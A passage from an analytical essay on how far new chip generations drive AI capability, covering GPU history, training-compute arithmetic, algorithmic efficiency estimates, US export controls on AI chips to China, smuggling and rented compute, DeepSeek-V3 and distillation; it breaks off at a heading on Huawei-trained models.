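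Biddle also used statistics on wars and battles since 1900. The side with the larger economy won only about six wars in ten, and having the larger army or newer weapons predicted victory little better than chance. These figures underestimate the value of strength, because countries that expect to lose badly often give in without a fight. The wars that do occur are therefore more evenly matched than random pairings of states would be. Biddle's data did not record how armies had used cover, reserves or combined arms, so he tested the theory indirectly, by checking whether battle results had become more varied as weapons grew deadlier. They should have, if new weapons do much more harm to unskilled armies than to skilled ones.

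Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz tested the theory more directly in *What Determines Military Victory?* (2012). They used historical accounts to judge whether armies in a moderate number of cases had applied the modern system. Those that had were more likely to win, which gave Biddle qualified support. But historians know who won and may describe the winner's decisions as more skilful than they were, which is a problem for any rating of skill based on their accounts.

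Rating armies before they fight would avoid this bias, but it is hard to do well. Before the ground war of 1991, many analysts described the Iraqi army as battle-hardened after eight years of fighting Iran. They could count its tanks fairly accurately, but few foresaw how badly its soldiers would use them.

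## AI chips since 2012: how much progress came from new generations

AI training should be an easy case for the claim that hardware generations determine capability, because chips carry out the training themselves, whereas an army's results depend on the soldiers who use its tanks. Developers have used several generations of chips since 2012, and researchers have enough data on chips and models to estimate roughly how much the chips contributed to progress.

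### Why neural networks waited for graphics chips

A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting its parameters, the stored numbers that determine its answers. A method called backpropagation works backwards through the network's layers to find how each parameter contributed to an error. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) dates its invention to 1963. By 1989 researchers had combined it with a type of network that suits images, but most researchers in the field did not take networks with many layers seriously until the early 2010s.

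Hooker blames much of this delay on hardware. An ordinary processor is good at varied instructions, but it handles them largely one after another and fetches its data through a narrow channel to memory. A neural network mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, a simple job that many small processors can share. Engineers built parallel machines in the 1980s, but several, including Japan's Fifth Generation computers, suited logic programs better than neural networks. Chips designed for neural networks had too few buyers to pay for improved versions.

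Video games created the market for graphics processing units (GPUs). A GPU draws a picture by doing the same simple calculation for many points on the screen at once, and the same circuits can multiply tables of numbers. In 2004 Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung made a neural network run almost 20 times as fast by using a GPU. Hooker notes that in 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, and that a year later another group did the same task with only two such cores and four GPUs.

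The best-known demonstration was AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto in 2012. They trained it for five to six days on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two gaming cards. Each card had only three gigabytes of memory, so they split the network between the two. In that year's ImageNet contest, AlexNet's five best guesses all missed the correct label for 15.3 per cent of the test pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The researchers expected faster cards and larger collections of pictures to improve the results further.

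AlexNet is good evidence that deep networks needed parallel chips, although the researchers also needed the labelled photographs, which had been available only since 2009. But it gives little support to the idea that the owner of the newest generation wins. The graphics cards were consumer products that cost about 500 dollars, and every rival team could have bought them. The Toronto team stood out for its choice of method and the code it wrote to run that method on graphics chips.

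Hooker's term "hardware lottery" also covers ideas held back because they don't suit the available hardware. She describes capsule networks, which were designed to fix weaknesses in how image networks handle rotation and position. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs, which makes them expensive to develop. A later article from SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, warns that researchers may be fitting all their ideas to GPUs without noticing what they miss. If a better method eventually needs a different kind of chip, a large stock of GPUs will lose much of its value. It is hard to say how likely this is, because nobody knows how well the neglected ideas would have worked on suitable hardware.

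### How training compute adds up

The amount of calculation that goes into a model is a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × training time

Chips are idle part of the time, waiting for data, so they never sustain their peak speed for long. When Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model in 2024, its chips ran at 38 to 43 per cent of their peak speed.

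Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip that came before the H100, at 35 per cent of peak speed. An A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. The run would therefore total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to outside estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4. An H100 can perform 989 trillion such operations per second, so the same run on 25,000 H100s would total about 3.2 times as much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses the same ratio, treating 16 A100s as equal to five H100s.

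A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need about seven times more compute than the H100s provide in 90 days. The developer could supply this by using twice as many chips, training for longer and switching to 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast. Because these factors multiply, their shares of the increase are easiest to compare as logarithms, which add up.

| Change | Factor | Logarithm (base 10) |
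|---|---|---|
| H100s instead of A100s | 3.17 | 0.50 |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 2 | 0.30 |
| 50,000 chips instead of 25,000 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 167 days instead of 90 | 1.86 | 0.27 |
| Total | 23.6 | 1.37 |

The faster chip accounts for 0.50 of the 1.37, or about 37 per cent of the increase. If the switch to 8-bit numbers also counts as a hardware gain, the share rises to almost 60 per cent. One reason to count it is that the H100 had circuits for 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the A100 lacked. But developers also had to learn how to train with such imprecise numbers without damaging the model, so part of the gain came from better methods.

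Over a longer period, faster chips account for a smaller share of the growth in training compute. AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations per second. If they achieved a third of that speed for six days, the training took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The run on 25,000 A100s used about 40 million times as much. Faster chips contributed a factor of about 200 to that increase, the larger number of chips a factor of 12,500 and the longer training time a factor of 15. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for about 30 per cent of the increase and additional chips for more than half.

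Developers still could not have managed without better chips. Matching the speed of the 25,000 A100s would have taken about five million of AlexNet's cards. Those cards would have drawn 1.2 gigawatts, the output of a large nuclear reactor, while the A100s draw about 10 megawatts. Being one generation behind is a much smaller handicap. Matching 25,000 H100s would take about 79,000 A100s and almost twice the electricity, which is expensive but feasible for a rich company or a government. A developer four or five generations behind would be unable to build a frontier model.

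### How fast the chips improve

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, measured these gains across 102 Nvidia chips released between the mid-2000s and 2025 and calculated how long each feature took to double. Nvidia has released its generations at irregular intervals, but these doubling times can be converted into average gains over two years.

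| Feature | Doubling time | Average gain over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 16-bit | 1.43 years | 2.6 times |
| Peak speed, 32-bit | 1.67 years | 2.3 times |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.3 to 3.4 years | 1.5 times |
| Price at release | 5.0 years | 1.3 times |
| Power consumption | about 15 years | 1.1 times |

Arithmetic speed has improved much faster than memory, so chips spend more of their time idle. Chips also became more expensive, which accounts for some of the improvement. Speed per dollar at 16-bit precision doubled about every two years.

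A good part of the gain in arithmetic speed came from specialisation. Nvidia added circuits for 16-bit numbers in 2016 and, a year later, units that multiply small tables of numbers in one step. Together these raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Nvidia has since moved on to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, and each halving of the number size usually doubles the speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues left these formats out of their rates because they do not think such reductions can continue. Designers can halve a 4-bit number only twice more, to a single bit.

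The newest generation's speed gain depends heavily on the smaller number formats. In *Vera Rubin*, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) calculate that Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell with 4-bit and 8-bit numbers but only 1.6 times as fast with 16-bit numbers. Rubin has 40 per cent more processing blocks, its clock runs 25 per cent faster, and each block handles twice as many of the small numbers at a time (1.4 × 1.25 × 2 = 3.5). At its highest setting, a Rubin chip draws up to 2,300 watts, compared with 1,000 to 1,400 for Blackwell, so its 16-bit speed per watt there is no better than Blackwell's. Nvidia's headline figure of a fivefold gain for inference depends on the chip being able to skip many zeros in the data. Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt this will work well in practice.

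Peak speed is also a poor guide to which chips developers choose. In 2017 Nvidia's best data-centre chip was 5.1 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as the best from its American rival AMD. By 2025 AMD's best chip was 12 per cent faster than Nvidia's, but Nvidia still dominated the market. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute much of its success to CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which works better and has more users than AMD's equivalent. Developers who switch to AMD have to rewrite and retest code that already runs well on Nvidia's chips, so a small speed advantage rarely justifies switching.

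Training compute has grown much faster than the speed of chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Chips' peak 16-bit speed grew about 1.6-fold a year, so faster chips supplied roughly a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale. IAPS cites a similar estimate, about 27 per cent.

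### Better models from the same compute

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. It improves when researchers find better network designs, training methods or data. If it doubles, the developer can train an equally good model with half the compute, or a better one with the same compute.

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on language models, cites three estimates, all between roughly threefold and fourfold a year, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a range of threefold to 60-fold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold a year and thinks there is an 80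 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The estimates in the studies he reviews range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their margins of error.

Researchers have two main ways of making these estimates. One is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least compute at different dates, and draw a line through them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did this for many levels of a general index of model quality and averaged the slopes, using weights chosen by judgement. Its estimate of 60 times a year means that the compute needed for a given level halves every two months. But each line is fitted to only a handful of models, and Ho found that the method occasionally gives absurd results, such as 30,000 times a year.

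The other method is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once. Ho used it in an earlier paper that assumed every laboratory had equally good techniques at a given date. He now calls that assumption clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting it could make the measured growth up to nine times slower, and Ho accepts that this may be a devastating objection. Both methods also miss most of the improvement in post-training, the later stage in which developers teach an already trained network to reason and follow instructions, because few developers publish how much compute they spend on it.

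A direct comparison of two models gives a lower figure. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, with about as much compute as GPT-3, released in 2020, but the newer model does much better on a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculates that this implies a twofold to fivefold improvement per year.

The range matters to a country with fewer chips. If a developer has a tenth of the leader's compute and both can use the same methods, it can reach the leader's present level in just over two years if efficiency triples each year, or in less than seven months if efficiency grows 60-fold each year. It would still be behind at that point, because the leader improves in the meantime.

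Researchers define effective compute as training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. It allows a rough estimate of how much of the overall progress came from faster chips, assuming training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and chip speed 1.6-fold.

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Share from faster chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 times | 23 per cent |
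| 3 times | 12 times | 19 per cent |
| 10 times | 41 times | 13 per cent |
| 50 times | 205 times | 9 per cent |

On these figures, new generations of chips accounted for between a tenth and a quarter of the growth in effective compute. The calculation treats chip speed, chip numbers and efficiency as independent, but they probably are not. For example, some improvements in method may be of little use to a developer who lacks the compute to exploit them.

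### Whether efficiency itself needs large compute

Gundlach and colleagues tested how far the value of better methods depends on the amount of compute. An earlier study, which Ho had worked on, estimated the total improvement in language models between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach's team took a small modern network, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Even after adding published estimates for changes they had not tested, such as better data, they could explain less than a hundredfold improvement at small scale.

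They then compared two network designs at several sizes. An LSTM, the standard design for language before 2017, reads a text one word after another. A Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, can process all the words of a passage at once during training. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. By extending this trend to the compute levels of 2023, they estimated that the move from LSTMs to early Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

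Gundlach and colleagues found a second change that depends on scale, in how developers divided their compute. Until 2022, many developers built very large networks and trained them on too little text. DeepMind researchers then showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that network size and the amount of training text should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues put this correction at a factor of 3.7 at 2023 levels of compute, and the improvements that do not depend on scale at a factor of 2.6. Multiplied by the factor for the first change, these give a total of about 3,360. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of that total on a logarithmic scale.

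If they are right, developers still need compute despite efficiency gains. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards, methods might have become only about 20 times more efficient in ten years, less than the 32-fold gain expected from hardware. A laboratory with few chips would get far less out of the same published methods than a company with many, though the company's chips would not have to be the newest.

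The evidence for this is thin. None of the experiments used more than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the result depends on extending their trends by several orders of magnitude, and a small error in a slope leads to a very large error in the result. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale up Transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, which may make the older design look worse than it is. The total of 3,360 is still below the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5.

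Ho suspects that better data explains much of the rest. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier, and he doesn't think their designs differ nearly enough to explain such a gain. Developers have meanwhile replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered text and text written by other models. They also use distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. Distillation needs few chips once someone has trained the stronger model.

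Developing better methods takes less compute than using them at full scale. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations behind the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute the original research took. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. The inventors of the Transformer used one machine with eight graphics chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although some had to be run briefly on hundreds of chips to prove that they worked.

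Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, methods that companies keep secret, and later tests of whether an idea still helps in a large model. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, those later tests are essential, because small ones can miss the improvements that matter most. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects that by 2028 a typical one would take about 1,000 H100s, which is still a small fraction of what a frontier developer owns.

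*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also separates improvements that depend on compute from those that do not. It concludes that record amounts of compute remain sufficient for frontier capability but have become less necessary. "Sufficient" is too strong, since a developer with poor data or weak methods can fall short of the frontier however many chips it has, but the finding that record compute is less necessary fits Barnett's evidence.

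### A new generation as a threshold

In the arguments so far, a new generation makes calculation cheaper, and a rival can use more of the old chips instead. A stronger version of the capability claim is that some models might be impractical to train or run on older hardware, however many chips a developer has. Developers without the newest generation would then be unable to advance past a certain point. The best argument for such a threshold is based on chips' memory and the links between them.

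A model with five trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up five terabytes. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips with 180 gigabytes each has 13 terabytes of memory in one scale-up domain, enough for the model and the working data of many users. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, so the model would have to span eight servers and would nearly fill them. The links between servers are typically about a tenth as fast as those inside one.

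This affects how quickly the model can write. A language model produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Together, the 72 Blackwell chips read 576 terabytes per second (72 × 8). If they have to read all the model's parameters for every token, each token takes about nine milliseconds, and a user receives about 115 tokens per second.

The slow links make it hard for the H100 servers to share the work on a single token, but the developer can give each server an eighth of the network's layers and pass the token from one server to the next. Only one server then works on a given reply at any moment, and its eight chips together read 26.8 terabytes per second (8 × 3.35). Reading all five terabytes takes 187 milliseconds, so the user receives about five tokens per second. Blackwell is about 21 times as fast. A factor of nine comes from having more chips work on a token together,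 and a factor of 2.4 from each chip's faster memory.

The other seven servers, however, can work on replies for other users at the same time. The 64 H100s together read 214 terabytes per second, so the Blackwell rack produces only about 2.7 times as much text in total. The older hardware can run the model, but each user has to wait much longer. The wait would matter a lot for a programming assistant that writes thousands of tokens per task, but little for a job that can run overnight.

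Developers can also partly avoid the limit. Many large models are divided into sub-networks called "experts" and use only a few of them for each token, so they read far fewer parameters than this example assumes. Storing each parameter in half a byte would let the five-trillion-parameter model fit into four H100 servers. Five servers of H200s, which are Hopper chips with more memory, would hold it without this compression. AlexNet's designers got past a similar limit in 2012 by splitting their network between two cards.

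Training depends less on the size of a scale-up domain, because the chips in a frontier run have to exchange data over the slower links whatever their generation. Larger domains still help developers reach a higher share of peak speed. They matter more in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by generating huge numbers of practice answers and getting a score for each, so generating them slowly delays training.

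Counting FLOP misses most of these differences. In November 2026 Epoch introduced an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that, by this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Judging newer hardware by its arithmetic speed therefore understates how useful it is for running agents. The index describes what the hardware can deliver and does not measure whether the models became more capable.

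### Frontier models that test the threshold

Google has reached the frontier with its own chips, so the newest Nvidia chips are not necessary to get there. It trains its Gemini models on TPUs, which it designs for neural networks. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs reached the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Claude is less clear evidence, because Anthropic trains and runs its models on a mixture of Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs, which makes it hard to credit a particular model to one kind of chip.

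These examples are weaker evidence against a threshold in memory and links between chips, because Google's and Amazon's chips are also advanced and work in large groups. Chu and colleagues note that Google was linking TPUs at rack scale before Nvidia did, and that Amazon's Trainium 3 and AMD's newest racks now compete with Nvidia's. A developer without any large scale-up domain would be in a different position from Google.

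Google's early start counts against the view that a large domain is sufficient. By 2021 it could connect 4,096 TPUs in one system, when a standard Nvidia server held eight chips. The TPU links were slower, and each chip connected directly only to its neighbours, so the two designs are not equivalent. Even so, Google had this system two years before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, which OpenAI reportedly trained on A100s. GPT-4 was stronger than Google's language models at the time, and Google took until the end of that year to come close. The difference probably had more to do with what each company chose to build and how soon it committed large resources to it.

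OpenAI's later models show that capability can rise even without an increase in total training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, although GPT-5 was clearly better in most uses. OpenAI does not publish these figures. It had probably found that additional effort brought better results when spent on training a smaller network to reason than on building a larger one. Ho likewise observes that capabilities rose in the year before his article without much growth in training compute, and attributes most of the improvement to better data.

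Reasoning also moves some of the computation from training to inference. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute, but these models use more compute to answer because they first write long chains of intermediate steps. OpenAI also needed a great deal of compute for the experiments that led to GPT-5. The model is therefore good evidence that a developer can advance the frontier without a larger training run, but it gives little reason to think that a developer with few chips could have done the same. Epoch expected the decrease in training compute to be temporary and thought that OpenAI would probably use more again for GPT-6.

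## Chinese AI developers under American chip restrictions

OpenAI chose to use less compute for GPT-5, but Chinese developers have had less choice since October 2022, when the United States began restricting which AI chips they could buy. If newer chips lead to more capable AI, Chinese models should have fallen further behind as the restrictions tightened. The restrictions are the closest thing to an experiment on the capability claim, but the results are hard to interpret because both governments kept changing the rules and Chinese companies kept finding ways around them.

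### Four years of rules

The American rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800 that the government set in October 2022. At first a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded this limit and also had fast links to other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the links on its A100 and H100 and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 still belonged to the newest generation and calculated as fast as an H100.

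In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition about links, which ended sales of both chips. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,400, compared with almost 16,000 for the H100. This made it poor for training, but its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good for inference. In December 2024 the government also banned sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need.

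The Trump administration loosened some of these limits. In May 2025 it shelved a Biden-era rule, and according to Mint this allowed Chinese companies to rent Nvidia chips in other countries. Officials worried that Chinese companies had also bought Blackwell servers through foreign subsidiaries (Stanciuc, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, 2026). The government then reminded exporters in May 2026 that Chinese-owned companies needed a licence wherever they were (law firm Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026).

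In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The next month the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would deny licences for such chips. It also caps shipments of each chip to China at half the volume shipped to American customers. It is unclear how many H200s arrived. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that Nvidia stopped shipping them despite holding some licences, and that Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong.

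The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers rented chips. A data centre anywhere outside the United States now needs a licence to give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP. That threshold, reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), equals about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments.

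ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* points out two gaps in this rule. The rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. It also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose what users see in a video or shopping app. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs such systems and also builds advanced AI models, and an inspector would struggle to tell which one a rented chip was being used for.

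### Where China's compute comes from

Chinese companies use chips made in China, American chips bought legally, smuggled chips and rented chips. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), the Institute for Progress (IFP) put the total at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026 and, before the November rule, expected it to reach 8.8 million in 2027.

Huawei is the main Chinese supplier of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* warns that without foreign memory, Huawei's output of computing power could fall from less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to about 1 per cent by 2028. David Feith, who supports the controls, cites an IFP estimate of Huawei's output as only 1 to 2 per cent of the American total. He adds that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

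Shortages of manufacturing capacity and memory hold Huawei back. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, is running at 98 per cent of capacity, and The Straits Times reports that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, only about 16 per cent of Huawei's AI chips this year contain Chinese-made memory. The rest rely on stockpiled memory, smuggled memory or slower substitutes.

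Huawei's CloudMatrix makes up for weak chips by linking 384 of them, which limits how many systems Huawei can build. If Huawei put all 1.5 million chips that Epoch expects it to make in 2026 into these systems, it could build about 3,900. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would fill about 82,000 racks of 72 chips each. Each CloudMatrix also costs $8 million, which smaller Chinese developers cannot afford.

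Smuggling is the hardest source to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute at the time. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the low end is well supported and the rest is an allowance for undiscovered cases.

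Trade statistics provide some independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion dollars of exports to China. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) find a similar mismatch with Taiwan. Two countries' trade figures often differ because one records where goods were made and the other where they were sent, and these figures include ordinary servers. But Nanos and colleagues calculate average prices of 350,000 to 450,000 dollars per machine, which are typical only of AI servers. They estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips now in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. That is enough for roughly 1.1 million H100s if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. IFP's estimate that smuggled chips supply 22 per cent of China's compute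 in 2026 implies almost the same number.

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), from the research organisation C4ADS, traces smuggled chips through Chinese universities and Southeast Asian traders. In one American prosecution, an inspector in a warehouse saw dummy servers with stickers peeled off the real ones. Enforcement can still work. After Malaysia began requiring export permits, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent.

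Estimates of the share of China's AI compute that is rented abroad range from about a fifth (ChinaTalk) to roughly 30 per cent (Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm), with IFP's estimate at 24 per cent. But ChinaTalk calculates that rented chips make up a third of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models, because they are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives of training data in each suitcase, to train a model on about 300 rented servers.

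Ratios of American to Chinese compute vary widely because they measure different things. The chips American companies design each year have about 50 times the total computing power of those China makes. The gap in the computing power each country can use is much smaller, since China also uses American chips. An earlier estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's share at about an eighth of the world's total. IFP puts the ratio between the leading American and Chinese developers at 16 to one, including the computing power the Chinese developers rent. This ratio is the most useful for explaining why Chinese models lag behind American ones.

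### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The index behind this figure combines results on many tests and has wide margins of error. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 152 on the index and DeepSeek-V3.2, released ten days earlier, scored 145. With those margins, the difference could be anywhere from less than two points to 16.

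According to NDTV, the British government's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged by four to seven months in 2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Bloomberg Intelligence compared test scores instead, and The Next Web reports that its measure of China's gap with the US fell to a record low of 6 per cent, from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. Gaps in scores also shrink when the leaders approach the top of a test, so this figure is weaker evidence of catching up than the institute's.

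Chinese developers were already behind American ones before the controls. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and Huawei's PanGu-α, one of the first Chinese language models of that size, followed 11 months later. One pair of models is a poor baseline, but it suggests that the controls did not create the lag. The lag also did not grow steadily in the four years after October 2022; by the institute's figures, it was shorter in 2026 than in 2025.

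### Why sixteen times the compute means a lead of months

A large gap in compute can mean a short gap in time because effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, grows fast. Suppose the leader has *k* times as much compute as the follower, both use the same methods, and both multiply their effective compute by *g* each year. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after log *k* ÷ log *g* years. If *k* is 16 and *g* is 12, that takes about 13 months.

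IFP also estimates a 13-month lag, based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. Chinese developers' measured lag is only about half as long, and according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, IFP attributes the difference of roughly 6.5 months to distillation. 80,000 Hours describes the benefit as equal to having four times as many chips, which fits the formula because log 4 is half of log 16.

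The size of this unexplained part depends heavily on how fast methods improve. The table assumes that training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and that the real lag is 6.5 months.

| Efficiency gain per year | Expected lag from a 16-fold gap | Left for distillation and other causes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 16 months | 9.5 months |
| 3 times | 13 months | 7 months |
| 10 times | 9 months | 2.5 months |
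| 50 times | 6 months | none |

At the higher rates, Chinese developers would have needed little help from distillation to reach their current level. But the formula assumes that they learn every new American method immediately. Companies keep some methods secret, so the expected lag should be somewhat longer, which leaves more of the Chinese developers' progress to explain.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released its V3 model in December 2024. It trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about 57 days, or 2.79 million chip-hours. At a rental price of two dollars per chip-hour, the training would cost 5.6 million dollars. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and Nvidia lost almost 600 billion dollars of market value in one day as investors wondered whether developers still needed so many chips.

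DeepSeek reduced V3's compute mainly by dividing its network into "experts", so that the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Training compute is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter used, per training token. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion). Using all the parameters for every token would have taken about 18 times as much compute. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and, to save memory during text generation, compressed the data the model stores about earlier text.

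Other changes dealt with the H800's slow links, which were a result of the 2022 rule. The model's experts sit on different servers, so each token has to travel to the experts that process it. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers, and it reserved about 15 per cent of each chip's processing units for moving data while the rest kept calculating.

Meta used about 31 million H100 chip-hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, yet V3 did as well or better on most of the tests that DeepSeek published. Good engineering therefore reduced the chip-hours roughly tenfold compared with one large American competitor. V3's training compute is harder to compare with that of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, because neither company publishes the figures. The $5.6 million figure for V3 also excludes research, failed experiments and the purchase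 of the chips.

DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a then-current chip that it could buy legally until October 2023 and that had the same arithmetic speed as the H100. V3 is therefore good evidence that a developer can manage with fewer chips and slower links, but it provides no evidence about a developer that has to work a generation behind. Many people nevertheless took it as proof that the controls had failed, or that old chips were good enough.

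An efficiency advantage is also hard to keep. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a developer with little compute can catch up by inventing better methods and data faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, or learning from their models. BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, stresses the first of these in *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) and argues that scarcity pushed Chinese developers towards efficiency. But Epoch's Anson Ho sees little reason to expect them to innovate faster than companies that can run many more experiments. Once DeepSeek had published its methods, American companies could use them on far more chips.

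### What distillation adds

Many developers distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for large-scale extraction through unauthorised access (CNAS, 2026). Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, mainly on software engineering and long tasks. Anthropic has an interest in publicising such cases because it wants stricter controls on China, but it also holds the records.

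DeepSeek tested distillation by using R1 to produce about 800,000 worked answers and training smaller models on them. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 73 per cent of the problems in an American mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by scoring its answers to practice problems solved only 47 per cent. IFP used these results to estimate how much distillation helps Chinese developers. That is a large extrapolation, because the experiments involved small students with a much stronger teacher, and a student near the frontier probably has less to learn.

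Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a congressional committee that distillation does not fully explain China's progress. According to ChinaTalk, the total benefit of following could exceed IFP's 6.5 months, because followers can also buy training data and practice tasks that were new and expensive a few months earlier, read about promising techniques, and avoid ideas that did not work.

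American companies have begun to make distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects distillers to find ways round them. Traders in China already resell access to Claude, and some sell the conversations as training data. Hiding the reasoning gives the least protection in programming, because customers still see the code and every action the model takes on their computers. A Chinese developer can run that code, keep what works and train on it.

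### Models trained on Huawei chips

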